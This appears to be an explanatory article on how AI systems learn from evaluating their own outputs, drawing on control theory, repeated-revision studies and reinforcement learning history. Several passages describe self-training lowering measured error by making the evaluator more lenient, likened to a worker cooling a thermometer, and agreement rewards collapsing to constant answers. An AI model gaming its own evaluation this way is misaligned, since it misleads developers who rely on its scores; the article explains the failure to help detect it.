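# How AI systems learn from evaluating their own outputs

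## What is learning from self-evaluation?

Learning from self-evaluation is a family of methods in which an AI system produces an output, judges it, and changes its behaviour based on that judgment. For example, suppose someone asks a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to calculate 17 × 24. The model writes eight solutions, with some randomness in each. Five end at 408 and three at 388, which is the result you get if you forget to carry a digit. Nobody supplies the correct answer. Instead, the same model is told to mark each solution correct or incorrect, and a training program adjusts the model to make solutions like those marked correct more likely. The process then repeats with another problem.

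The generator is the model when it produces answers. The evaluator, also called the verifier, judge or critic, is whatever scores those answers. Here it is the same model given a different instruction, but it can also be a second model, a person or a piece of software. The update is the step that uses the scores to change the model's behaviour. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) summarises most earlier self-improvement algorithms for language models as sampling many outputs, having the same model verify them, and training on those that pass.

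### How training changes a model

Given a prompt, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer, or completion, is finished. The model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine the probabilities. Developers first set them by training the model to predict a very large amount of text, much of it from the web.

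Since every token has a probability, so does every whole completion. The model is therefore, in effect, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, calls such a rule a policy, which is the standard term. Judging by the eight samples, the policy in the example puts roughly five eighths of its probability on 408.

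Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Training on the solutions marked correct is the simplest kind of fine-tuning. The program adjusts the weights to make each token of the kept solutions slightly more probable, and it does not use the discarded solutions.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with scores instead of examples to copy. Each score, called a reward, expresses how desirable an action was. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching a heater on and off at random. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many trials, the learning algorithm shifts the thermostat's policy towards heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole completion usually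 counts as one action with one reward.

It is often easier to rank two answers than to grade them. A preference pair records such a ranking and consists of a prompt, a chosen completion and a rejected one. In the example, any solution marked correct can be paired with any solution marked incorrect. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) build their training data this way in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using the same model to write and mark the solutions.

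All of this can push a model too far, and the usual brake is a KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a prompt x and possible completions y, with π as the current policy and π_ref as a frozen copy from before training, it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is zero when the two policies agree everywhere. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times this quantity, where the developer chooses β. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain what the penalty is for: it holds the policy near the kind of text on which the source of rewards is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. They also give the policy that maximises the penalised objective, in which each completion's new probability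 is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(reward / β).

Suppose the evaluator gives 1 to the answers that end at 408, which start with five eighths of the probability, and 0 to the rest. The ideal update raises their share to about 82% with β = 1 and about 99% with β = 0.25. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't affect whether the reward favors the right answers. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some developers now omit this penalty.

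Two update rules recur in this research. One is direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, which learns directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the chosen completion relative to the rejected one, and it makes the largest updates on pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. Its formula already includes the KL penalty.

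Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of completions to one prompt, scores each, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes completions that score above the average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If five of eight completions score 1 and three score 0, each 1 gets a weight of about +0.77 and each 0 a weight of about −1.29. If all eight score the same, the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

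### What separates one method from another

The most important distinction is whether the judgement is internal or external. An internal judgement comes from the model, without any new information from outside. The model may state a verdict in words, or a program may compute a reward from the model's confidence or from agreement among its samples. A majority-vote reward, for instance, goes to answers that match the most frequent one. An external judgement comes from something other than the model, such as a reference answer, a test run or a proof checker. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) also lists outside knowledge sources and evaluation metrics.

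Many systems mix the two. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which people write a set of principles and the model uses them to criticise and revise its own outputs, then learns from preferences that an AI has generated. *When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes Absolute Zero, in which the model invents its own tasks but a program checks the answers by running code. That judgement is external even though no human has labelled anything.

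Researchers differ on which kinds of evaluation count as internal. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) reserve "intrinsic" for rewards based on confidence or agreement. They classify self-verification as external because it exploits tasks in which checking is easier than solving. But if the same model does the checking and sees only the question and the answer, it receives no outside information, so its judgement is internal for the purpose of tracing errors.

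A person's role in such a system is also easy to overlook. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 observation that EURISKO's success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand.

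The phrase "closed loop" adds to the confusion because researchers use it differently. Control engineers apply it to any system whose measured output feeds back into its next action, a view of adaptive behaviour that Norbert Wiener's cybernetics popularised in 1948. This includes systems that rely on outside measurements, such as a thermostat that reads a room's temperature. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, also use the term broadly. Their "closed-loop lifecycle" has to run without continuing human annotation, but it may contain teacher models, reward models and separate verifiers. Qi and colleagues use the term much more strictly. Their learner gets a set of unlabelled prompts and a base model, and that model must produce every solution, reward, comment and preference label. *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*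 (2026) has a similar restriction, which it calls zero-label.

From here on, "closed loop" is used in the strict sense that every judgement comes from the model being trained. Even such a loop depends on human input from before it starts. The base model has already been trained on a great deal of human writing, and Qi and colleagues begin with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, because one model has to act on two different role prompts.

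Methods also differ in whether the evaluation changes the model's weights or only text. According to *ANCHOR*, Self-Refine has a model comment on its own output and revise it over several rounds without changing the weights. Reflexion turns feedback on a task, either external or simulated by the model, into written reflections and stores them in a memory for later attempts.

Ren and colleagues describe an AI agent as a model plus a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Changes to the scaffold are fast and easy to reverse, whereas changes to the weights take more time and computation and affect the model's behaviour across tasks. Their definition of self-improvement requires a lasting change, so it excludes revising an answer when nothing carries over after the task. Yang and colleagues include refinement during use as one stage of self-improvement. The disagreement is mostly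 about terminology, but a bad weight update can do more damage than a bad revision, which affects only one answer. The update can make many later answers worse and, if the model is also the evaluator, its later evaluations too.

This is why it matters whether the evaluator stays fixed or changes with the generator. In the opening example, the two share weights, so every update changes both. A developer who wants a consistent standard can evaluate outputs with a frozen copy of the model, or with something that training doesn't change, such as a proof checker. Qi and colleagues take a middle course when they repeat their loop. The current model labels a whole batch, training runs on those fixed labels, and the updated model then labels the next batch.

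Keeping the evaluator fixed and updating it alongside the generator both have drawbacks. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that an old reward model (a model trained to predict scores) may no longer be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed. Its iterative version of GRPO therefore retrains the reward model on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of historical data. Updating the evaluator keeps it from becoming outdated, but a rise in scores between rounds could then mean either that the outputs improved or that the evaluator became more lenient.

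| Method | Source of the judgement | What changes | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Internal: the model comments on its own output | Text of the answer | Fixed |
| Constitutional AI | Mixed: the model judges by principles that people wrote | Weights | Written principles fixed |
| Absolute Zero | External: a program runs code to check answers | Weights | Fixed |
| Iterative loop of Qi and colleagues | Internal: the model marks its own solutions | Weights | Changes each round |

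### Why developers want such loops, and what stands in the way

The established way to get a reward for open-ended work is to have people judge it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports that OpenAI used comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT, whose training method ChatGPT largely followed. Comparisons that need a specialist cost more, and specialists have limited time.

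For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the human comparison by checking the output against a known answer or testing whether the program runs successfully. Someone still has to supply problems with reliable answers, and He and colleagues point out that further progress depends on harder problems, whose answers are harder to obtain.

Money does not fully solve the problem. Once a model matches or exceeds the experts in a field, their labels may no longer distinguish its good answers from its slightly flawed ones. Song et al. observe that borrowing labels from a stronger model requires having one, and the developer of the most capable system does not. He et al. call this the supervision bottleneck. It seems most severe for work that can't be checked mechanically, such as a long argument or a research plan. Software can still check a formal proof, however capable the model that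 wrote it.

Scarcity explains why an internal signal would be useful, but not whether it would be accurate. The main reason to hope it would be is that checking can be easier than producing. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, while confirming that 89 × 97 equals 8,633 takes a few seconds. If the same is true of a model's own work, its evaluations may contain information that its first attempts did not use. Song and colleagues measure this benefit as the generation-verification gap, which is the gain in average quality from reweighting outputs by an evaluator's scores.

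The central difficulty is that the evaluator may share the generator's mistakes. In the 17 × 24 example, suppose the evaluator passes all five right solutions and catches two of the three wrong ones. The model then trains on six solutions, of which five (83%) are right, compared with 62.5% of the solutions it generated. But if the model drops the carry because of a persistent flaw in how it multiplies, and the same flaw affects its checking, it may pass the three solutions that end at 388 and fail the five that end at 408. The update works the same way in both cases, so it would reinforce the error as effectively as it would have reinforced the right answer.

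Asking an evaluator the same question repeatedly only helps with mistakes it makes some of the time. Qi and colleagues query the evaluator several times about each solution and keep the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agree. If the evaluator makes the same mistake every time, its verdicts will be unanimous but wrong, and will pass even a strict threshold. A second model helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's, but two models trained on much the same text may well make the same errors. A pocket calculator can do far less than a language model, but it is a better evaluator of a sum where the model forgets to carry, because it does not make that mistake.

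## What does control theory say about a loop that measures itself?

A model that makes the same mistake when it calculates and when it checks has much the same problem as a thermostat with a faulty thermometer. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with feedback, describes the thermostat's problem exactly.

Åström and Murray (2006) use the thermostat, a standard teaching example, in their textbook. The reference is the temperature that someone sets, the sensor is a thermometer, and the process is the room with its heater. The error is the reference minus the thermometer's reading. The controller turns that error into an action, such as switching on the heater. Anything else that changes the temperature, such as an open window, is a disturbance.

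*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a control loop. The language model is the system under control, human feedback is the signal, and reinforcement learning is the controller. In self-evaluation, the model's own judgement replaces the human feedback, so the model is also the sensor.

### What feedback corrects and what it copies

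Suppose an air conditioner cools a room in proportion to the error. Let r be the target, y the true temperature and n the sensor error, so that the thermometer reads y + n. The disturbance d is how far outside heat would push the room from its target if the air conditioner did nothing. The loop gain L is how many degrees the controller and process together move the room for each degree of measured error. Once the room has settled,

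y = L(r − y − n) + d.

Moving the terms in y to one side gives (1 + L)y = L(r − n) + d, and dividing by 1 + L gives

y = d/(1 + L) + [L/(1 + L)] · (r − n).

Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, takes the same steps for systems with many inputs and outputs.

If we measure every temperature as a difference from the target, then r = 0. A hot afternoon would leave the room 10 degrees too warm (d = 10), and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high (n = 2).

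| Loop gain L | Left by the disturbance | Left by the sensor error | True temperature | Thermometer reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 1.67 | −1.67 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| 99 | 0.1 | −1.98 | −1.88 | 0.12 |

Stronger feedback removes nearly all of the disturbance but reproduces nearly all of the sensor error. At L = 5, the remaining disturbance and the reproduced sensor error cancel. As L increases further, the reading gets closer to the target while the room gets colder than the target. Controllers with integral action keep adding corrections for as long as any measured error remains. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) shows that if such a loop settles, its measured error is zero. In this room, the reading would then match the target while the actual temperature was 2 degrees too low.

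Feedback still helps a lot when the sensor is accurate. In an example from Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a 1% uphill grade slows a car by 5 mph with a fixed throttle, but by only about 0.05 mph under cruise control with a loop gain of 100. The engine and the road can vary considerably with little effect on the speed. But the example assumes the speedometer is exact. If it read 2 mph too high, the same cruise control would hold the car almost 2 mph too slow. By analogy, a mediocre generator can gain a lot from feedback if its evaluator is accurate, but a biased evaluator may make a good generator worse.

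Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese show in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* that this trade-off is unavoidable at any one frequency. The fractions 1/(1 + L) and L/(1 + L) add up to one, so a loop that removes 90% of a disturbance lets in 90% of the sensor error. Engineers can usually manage this by using a high gain for slow changes and a low gain for fast ones, because disturbances tend to change slowly and measurement noise quickly.

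Lowering the gain does not help with a constant measurement error, because that error is at the low-frequency end, where the gain has to be high. A thermometer that always reads 2 degrees high has this kind of error, and so does an evaluator that drops the carry every time it checks an addition.

A sensor can also be accurate but in the wrong place. The Pearson chapter describes a thermostat near a roaring fireplace that leaves someone in the study cold. An evaluator that responds to how confident an answer sounds has a similar fault, because it may measure confidence very well but not the quality of the answer.

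So far d and n have been unrelated, but when a model checks its own work, one flaw can produce both. In the extreme case, the room is 10 degrees too warm and the thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, so n = −10. The reading matches the target and the air conditioner stays off. Raising the gain doesn't help, since the equation gives y = 1 + 9 = 10 at L = 9 and y = 0.1 + 9.9 = 10 at L = 99. If the thermometer misses only half of the disturbance (n = −5), a gain of 99 brings the room down to 5.05 degrees above the target, because the loop corrects only for the half that the thermometer registers.

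### When repeated corrections settle

The equation above assumes that the loop settles. To see when it does, follow the error from one step to the next. If the controller corrects a share k of the error each time, then

error(t+1) = (1 − k) · error(t).

Suppose a loop subtracts k times its current error at each step. With k = 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5, then 2.5. With k = 1.5, the error overshoots to −5, then becomes 2.5, and still shrinks toward zero. At k = 2 it alternates between 10 and −10 forever, and above 2 it grows. The loop therefore converges for any k between 0 and 2.

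A constant sensor error n doesn't change that range. The correction becomes k · (error(t) + n), and the true error converges to −n instead of zero. The value of k affects how fast the error converges, but not its final value.

Delay does change the range. If each correction uses the measurement from one step earlier, then

error(t+1) = error(t) − k · error(t−1),

and k must lie between 0 and 1. Take k = 1.5 again, which was safe before, and start with two errors of 10. The next values are −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25. Each correction responds to an error that has already changed, so it pushes too hard or in the wrong direction.

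Real heaters and thermometers also respond late, and Åström and Murray point out that a good thermostat therefore switches the heater off before the room reaches the target. Åström calculates that a person with a reaction lag of 0.07 seconds can reliably balance a stick only if it is longer than about half a metre, because shorter sticks fall faster. A camera-based controller with a lag of 0.02 seconds can balance a 4-centimetre stick. Too much gain makes a public-address system squeal when the microphone picks up its own loudspeakers.

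Self-training has delays like this. In the batch-by-batch loop of Qi and colleagues, later updates in a round use verdicts from an earlier version of the model. Smaller updates should make overshooting less likely, but no formula like k < 1 gives the safe limit for a language model.

Two more terms are useful for loops that work on text. A fixed point is a state that an update leaves unchanged, so that F(x) = x if F is the update. A contraction is an update that brings any two states closer together by at least a constant factor:

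distance(F(x), F(y)) ≤ ρ · distance(x, y), with ρ less than 1.

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating a contraction in a space with no gaps leads to the same fixed point from every starting point. Updates that don't meet these conditions may behave differently. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) mentions repeating cycles and more complicated patterns.

A contraction can converge to a wrong answer. For example, an update that replaces any estimate of 17 × 24 with the average of that estimate and 388 halves the distance between any two estimates, so it is a contraction with ρ = 0.5. Even if the estimate starts at the right answer, 408, it moves to 398, then 393, and converges to 388.

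### What happens when a model keeps revising a text

Since 2025 several studies have treated repeated revision as a system of this kind, with a text as the state and one call to a language model as the update. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a 2025 machine-learning conference ten times each. They instructed the model to make the writing clearer and more concise while preserving every claim and number. They measured each revision by its edit distance (the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the next) divided by the length of the longer version.

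Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds. A text counted as approximately settled when two revisions in a row each changed less than 2% of it and altered its word count by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts met that standard, after an average of 2.42 revisions at the model's default temperature, the setting that controls randomness in choosing each token, and 1.38 at temperature 0. Exact fixed points, where the model returned the text unchanged, took longer. At the default setting, 94% of the abstracts reached one, after 4.66 revisions on average, and at temperature 0 all of them did, after 2.60. A smaller set of 15 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in common use, behaved similarly.

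The average size of the edits at the default temperature closely followed the curve

Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 · e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070.

The first term shrinks by about 60% per round. The second is a noise floor, the amount of editing that continues however many rounds the model runs. It amounts to about ten characters in a 1,500-character abstract, perhaps some punctuation and a word or two. In the last round 44% of the abstracts still changed, although nearly all had come back unchanged in an earlier round. Even at temperature 0, 8% changed in the last round. A fully deterministic update could not leave a fixed point, so some randomness must have remained.

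The same lead author offers an explanation in a second paper. Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, suppose that each revision shrinks the expected distance to some preferred text by a factor ρ and adds at most an amount σ of random variation. The expected distance after t rounds is then at most

ρ^t · (starting distance) + σ/(1 − ρ),

which has the same shape as the measured curve, a decaying term plus a floor. The fitted decay rate implies ρ ≈ 0.397.

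Wu, Yu and Yin acknowledge that the good fit doesn't show that revision is a contraction. Following one draft shows that its edits get smaller, but not whether different drafts would become more alike. For example, a spelling corrector settles after one pass, but it never makes two different essays more alike, because every correctly spelled text is a fixed point. To test for contraction, they propose revising several drafts and measuring whether the distances between them shrink at the predicted rate.

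The instructions probably explain some of the convergence too. The prompt in the abstract study told GPT-5.5 to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked for paraphrases instead, so the model had to change something every time. They ran 15 rounds on 1,000 English sentences with eight models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input.

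When the models paraphrased a sentence repeatedly, the versions fell into cycles of two, each resembling the one from two rounds before, instead of ranging across the many possible wordings. One sentence about the filibuster began "In this way", then "In this manner", then "In this way" again. Wang and colleagues measured the pattern as one minus the average edit distance between versions two rounds apart. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. A high score doesn't prove there is a cycle, since a text that had stopped changing would score a perfect 1. Their comparison of every round with every other is better evidence, because the odd-numbered versions form one cluster and the even-numbered versions form another.

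Neither choosing at random among four paraphrasing prompts nor alternating among four models (two from OpenAI and one each from the Llama and Qwen families) broke the cycle. Wang and colleagues infer that different models tend toward the same forms of expression. Their experiment concerned wording, so it can't show that these models would share errors of judgement, but it gives reason to doubt that swapping in a second model always adds something new.

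A more drastic change of prompt does alter the loop's behaviour. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in two loops of 50 rounds, both starting from the same sentence about music. To compare the texts' meanings, he converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and calculated a similarity score calibrated against human ratings.

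One prompt asked the model to make the sentence slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. Each version's similarity to the previous one was between 0.82 and 0.95, and similarity to the original levelled off near 0.75. The other prompt asked for a summary followed by an abstract negation of its main idea. Similarity between successive versions then fluctuated mostly between 0.2 and 0.6 without settling, and similarity to the original stayed mostly below 0.2. Tacheny calls the first regime contractive and the second exploratory. The study used one model, one starting sentence and one reported run per prompt, so it shows that the prompt can change the regime, but not how often it does.

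He also defines an oscillatory regime, which neither of his prompts produced. The paraphrasing cycles are one example. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes another from a study of repeated code refactoring (rewriting code without changing what it does), in which some prompts made the code alternate among a few variants.

None of these regimes indicates whether a text is correct. If one of the 50 abstracts had contained a false result, the prompt would have required GPT-5.5 to preserve it, and the abstract could have converged just as quickly. Wu and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare versions of ten abstracts. It chose the final version every time and gave full marks for preserving the technical meaning. This is some evidence that the writing improved, but preserving the original meaning doesn't show that the original was correct. Testing whether revision makes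 answers more accurate requires tasks with known answers. The usual rule of stopping when the edits become small saves computation but should not count as a quality check.

### Where the comparison with control theory breaks down

A thermostat's error is a number of degrees, but text has no agreed measure of distance. Changing "the answer is 408" to "the answer is 388" takes two character substitutions, while rewording a correct proof may take hundreds and leave it just as correct. Comparing embeddings comes closer to comparing meaning, but it requires choices such as a similarity threshold. In the rewriting loop, Tacheny found five clusters of similar versions with a strict threshold, two with a medium one and one with a loose one. Whether a text has "converged" therefore depends partly on the measure and threshold chosen.

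The feedback equation also assumes a linear process, in which doubling the correction doubles its effect and the contributions of d and n add up. Language models aren't linear. A small change to an instruction may do nothing or produce a completely different answer, so there is no single loop gain to use in the equation. Tacheny notes that classical stability theorems require mathematical conditions that researchers cannot verify for updates made by prompting a model. Fixed points, cycles and noise floors still usefully describe what happens, but the numerical limits on k don't apply.

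The most serious difference is that training can change the sensor. In the textbook equation, an air conditioner cannot alter its thermometer by cooling the room, because the sensor error n is given from outside. When generator and evaluator share weights, an update that changes the answers also changes the sensor error. The Pearson chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer's reading below 300 degrees. A supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch grew dangerously hot. Training on self-evaluations can lower the measured error in the same way, without anyone intending it, if the update makes the evaluator more lenient.

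Wu, Yu and Yin treat a new verifier as a change in the rule that governs the loop, rather than another step under the old rule. Any convergence rate estimated before the change may no longer apply. To detect such a change, they propose choosing test states in advance and comparing how the loop responds to them before and after. A developer could apply the same idea to an evaluator by having it mark the same set of answers after every round of training. Since the answers stay the same, a rise in their marks would mean that the evaluator has changed.

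## How does reinforcement learning learn from its own predictions?

For decades, reinforcement learning has used evaluators that change during training. In many of its algorithms, a system predicts how much reward it will receive, then corrects each prediction using a later one of its own. This often works because the calculation also includes some real reward, so the system isn't learning only from its own predictions. The ways it fails are simple enough to work out by hand.

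### Correcting one prediction with a later one

A state is the situation in which a system has to act, such as a position in a board game. The value of a state is the total reward the system would receive from then on, on average, if it followed its current policy. Later rewards usually count for less, so the calculation multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A value function V gives an estimate V(s) of the value of each state s.

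One way to learn these values, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait until the end and compare each prediction with the total reward that followed. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. When the system moves from state s to state s' and receives reward r, it calculates

TD error = r + γV(s') − V(s)

and adds a fraction α of this error to V(s). The target, r + γV(s'), is itself partly a guess, but it's usually a better guess than V(s), because it includes a reward that has already arrived and a prediction made one step later. Researchers call this use of one estimate to correct another bootstrapping.

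*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, illustrates the method with a drive home from work. The "reward" is the number of minutes each leg takes, with no discounting, and the value is the time remaining.

| Moment | Predicted minutes left | Next leg takes | Next prediction | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 30 | 5 | 35 | +10 |
| Reaching the car in the rain | 35 | 15 | 15 | −5 |
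| Leaving the highway | 15 | 10 | 10 | +5 |
| Behind a slow truck | 10 | 10 | 3 | +3 |
| Entering the home street | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.5, the first error raises the prediction at the office from 30 minutes to 35 as soon as the driver reaches the car. The five errors add up to 13 minutes, the difference between the first prediction and the 43 minutes the drive took. None of the driver's predictions has to be right for this to work, because the clock measures every leg and the time remaining on arrival is known to be zero.

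A second example from the book shows how such facts spread. A marker starts in the middle of a row of five squares and moves left or right at random until it leaves the row. Leaving on the right earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. All predictions start at 0.5. If the first walk ends on the left, every step before the last has a TD error of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The last step has an error of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so with α = 0.1 the prediction for the leftmost square falls to 0.45 and the others stay the same. Later walks spread the change to neighbouring squares. After 100 walks, the predictions are close to the true values, which run from 1/6 on the left to 5/6 on the right.

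TD learning can also make better use of limited data. Suppose state B appears in eight records and a reward of 1 follows it in six of them. State A appears in one record, where it leads to B and then to no reward. The Monte Carlo method gives A a value of 0, based on its single outcome. Repeated TD updates on the same records give A a value of 3/4, because A led to B and B's value is 3/4. If A always leads to B, this is the more sensible prediction. Sutton and Barto also report a proof that TD learning converges to the correct values for a fixed policy if each state has its own table entry and the updates shrink at a suitable rate.

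### Actors and critics

A reinforcement learning system has to choose actions as well as predict reward. In an actor-critic system, the actor (the policy) chooses actions and the critic (a learned value function) predicts reward. Sutton (1988) lists his own Adaptive Heuristic Critic, developed in 1983 and 1984, among the early systems to use TD learning.

Suppose the critic values a position at 0.5, and the actor makes a move that earns no immediate reward but leads to a position valued at 0.7. Without discounting, the TD error is +0.2, so the critic raises its estimate of the first position and the actor becomes more likely to make that move. If the next position had been valued at 0.3, the error would have been −0.2 and the move would have become less likely. The actor gets feedback after each move instead of a single result at the end.

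If the critic is wrong and the position it valued at 0.7 is really worth 0.3, the actor learns to make a bad move. But as the actor repeats the move, the system reaches the overvalued position more often, and the lower-than-predicted rewards that follow reduce the critic's estimate. A language model that approves its own wrong answer gets no such correction by repeating it. GRPO, the update rule described earlier, has no learned critic, but it needs accurate scores just as much.

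### Samuel's checkers program

Sutton identifies a 1950s checkers program as the earliest use of TD learning. Arthur Samuel described in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) how the program improved by playing against itself on an IBM 704 computer. It scored each position as a weighted sum of numerical features, such as freedom of movement. To choose a move, it usually looked at least three moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, and worked backwards, assuming that it would always choose the best move for itself and that its opponent would choose the worst for it.

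This search gave the current position a second score, based on what might happen later, and the program used that score to correct the earlier one. Suppose it scored a position at 4 and then, after both players had moved, its search scored the new position at 10. The difference of +6 would suggest that the first score was too low and that the features in the position's favour deserved more weight. The program tracked how often each feature's sign matched the sign of the difference, and set the weights from these counts.

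Both scores came from the same formula, but the second contained more information. The search followed the rules of checkers, so it could find that a player in an apparently even position would soon lose a piece. Samuel observed that the quality of the scoring formula matters less the further ahead a program looks.

The method rewards agreement between the two scores, but they can agree even if the program has no skill. In a footnote, Samuel admitted that a formula might just count the squares on the board. It would score every position at 64, both before and after a search, so the program would find no difference to correct. Language models trained on agreement among their own samples can similarly learn to give the same answer to every question.

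Samuel's safeguard was a term for piece advantage, which compared the two sides' pieces and counted kings as worth more. He fixed the term's weight so that learning could not change it, and wrote that this prevented the problem. But Sutton and Barto point out that the adjustable weights could in principle cancel the fixed term and make the score constant again. That would require other features that together track the number of pieces, so the safeguard made a constant score less likely but did not rule it out.

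The fixed term also defined the program's goal. Samuel noted that if he reversed the term's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and learning would only make it better at that game.

Game results had a limited role. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move, while another, Beta, kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game was stopped, Beta adopted Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set its largest adjustable weight to zero. Samuel thought this drastic change freed Alpha from weights that no small adjustment could improve. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead have removed formulas that were consistent but had little to do with winning. They describe the reset as Samuel's own intervention, but his paper describes it as automatic.

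In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Amateur opponents described it as "tricky but beatable", although its learning was still erratic. After Samuel made changes such as introducing new features less often, Alpha won 18 games, lost four and drew six. He warned that the two sets were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha's weights during some of the second set. An early version had compared new scores with old ones calculated before the latest weight change. This caused oscillations, which Samuel likened to those caused by long delays in an electrical feedback loop. He fixed them by recalculating the old score with the new weights. Eight years later, Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that the program played much better but still could not outplay masters.

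### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

A system can overestimate values even when its rewards are accurate. Q-learning, a widely used form of TD learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Its target is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate for any action available in the next state.

Suppose the next state has ten actions, each with a true value of 0, and each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, so Q-learning would, on average, value that state at about 1.54 instead of 0. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes how such an overestimate spreads to earlier states, whose targets depend on it. The same bias affects any procedure that keeps the highest of several noisy scores.

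Sutton and Barto built a small game to show the problem. Going right ends the game with a reward of zero. Going left leads to a choice among many actions, whose rewards average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. Going left is therefore worse on average, but Q-learning at first chooses it much more often than going right. Even after long training, it chooses left about 5% more often than is optimal.

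Double Q-learning addresses this problem by keeping two sets of value estimates, each learned from different experiences. It picks the action that looks best in one set and takes that action's value from the other. In the ten-action example, the second estimate averages 0, because its noise is independent of the noise that made the action look best in the first set.

The remedy is weaker if the errors are correlated. When the two sets of noise are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the average overestimate is 1.54ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves half the bias. *Deep Double Q-learning* reports that Double DQN, a popular version for neural networks, removes only part of the overestimation. This is probably partly because its second network is an older copy of the first, so the two are likely to share many errors.

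Double estimation can also be too pessimistic. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, with the same unit noise. The higher estimate averages 1.20, above the true best value of 1. With two independent sets of estimates, the first picks the better action about 76% of the time, so the second set's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, which is too low. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) finds that double estimation can leave learning stuck at poor solutions in a simplified model. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action before choosing the highest, and controls the bias by changing the number of estimates. It notes that actor-critic systems overestimate values too.

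### How predictions can grow without limit

A more serious failure can occur even without noise. Sutton and Barto consider two states whose estimated values are w and 2w, where w is a single adjustable number. The first state always leads to the second with no reward. If nothing that follows earns a reward either, both true values are 0, and w = 0 makes both estimates correct.

Suppose the system updates w only when it moves from the first state to the second. The TD error is

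0 + γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w,

so each update multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and w = 10, the error is 9.8 and w rises to 10.98. But the second state's estimate rises too, from 20 to 21.96, which makes the next error larger. After 100 updates, w is about 115,000.

This happens for any γ above 0.5, however small α is. Each correction pushes w further from zero, so a smaller α only slows its growth, whereas smaller corrections could prevent overshooting in the thermostat example.

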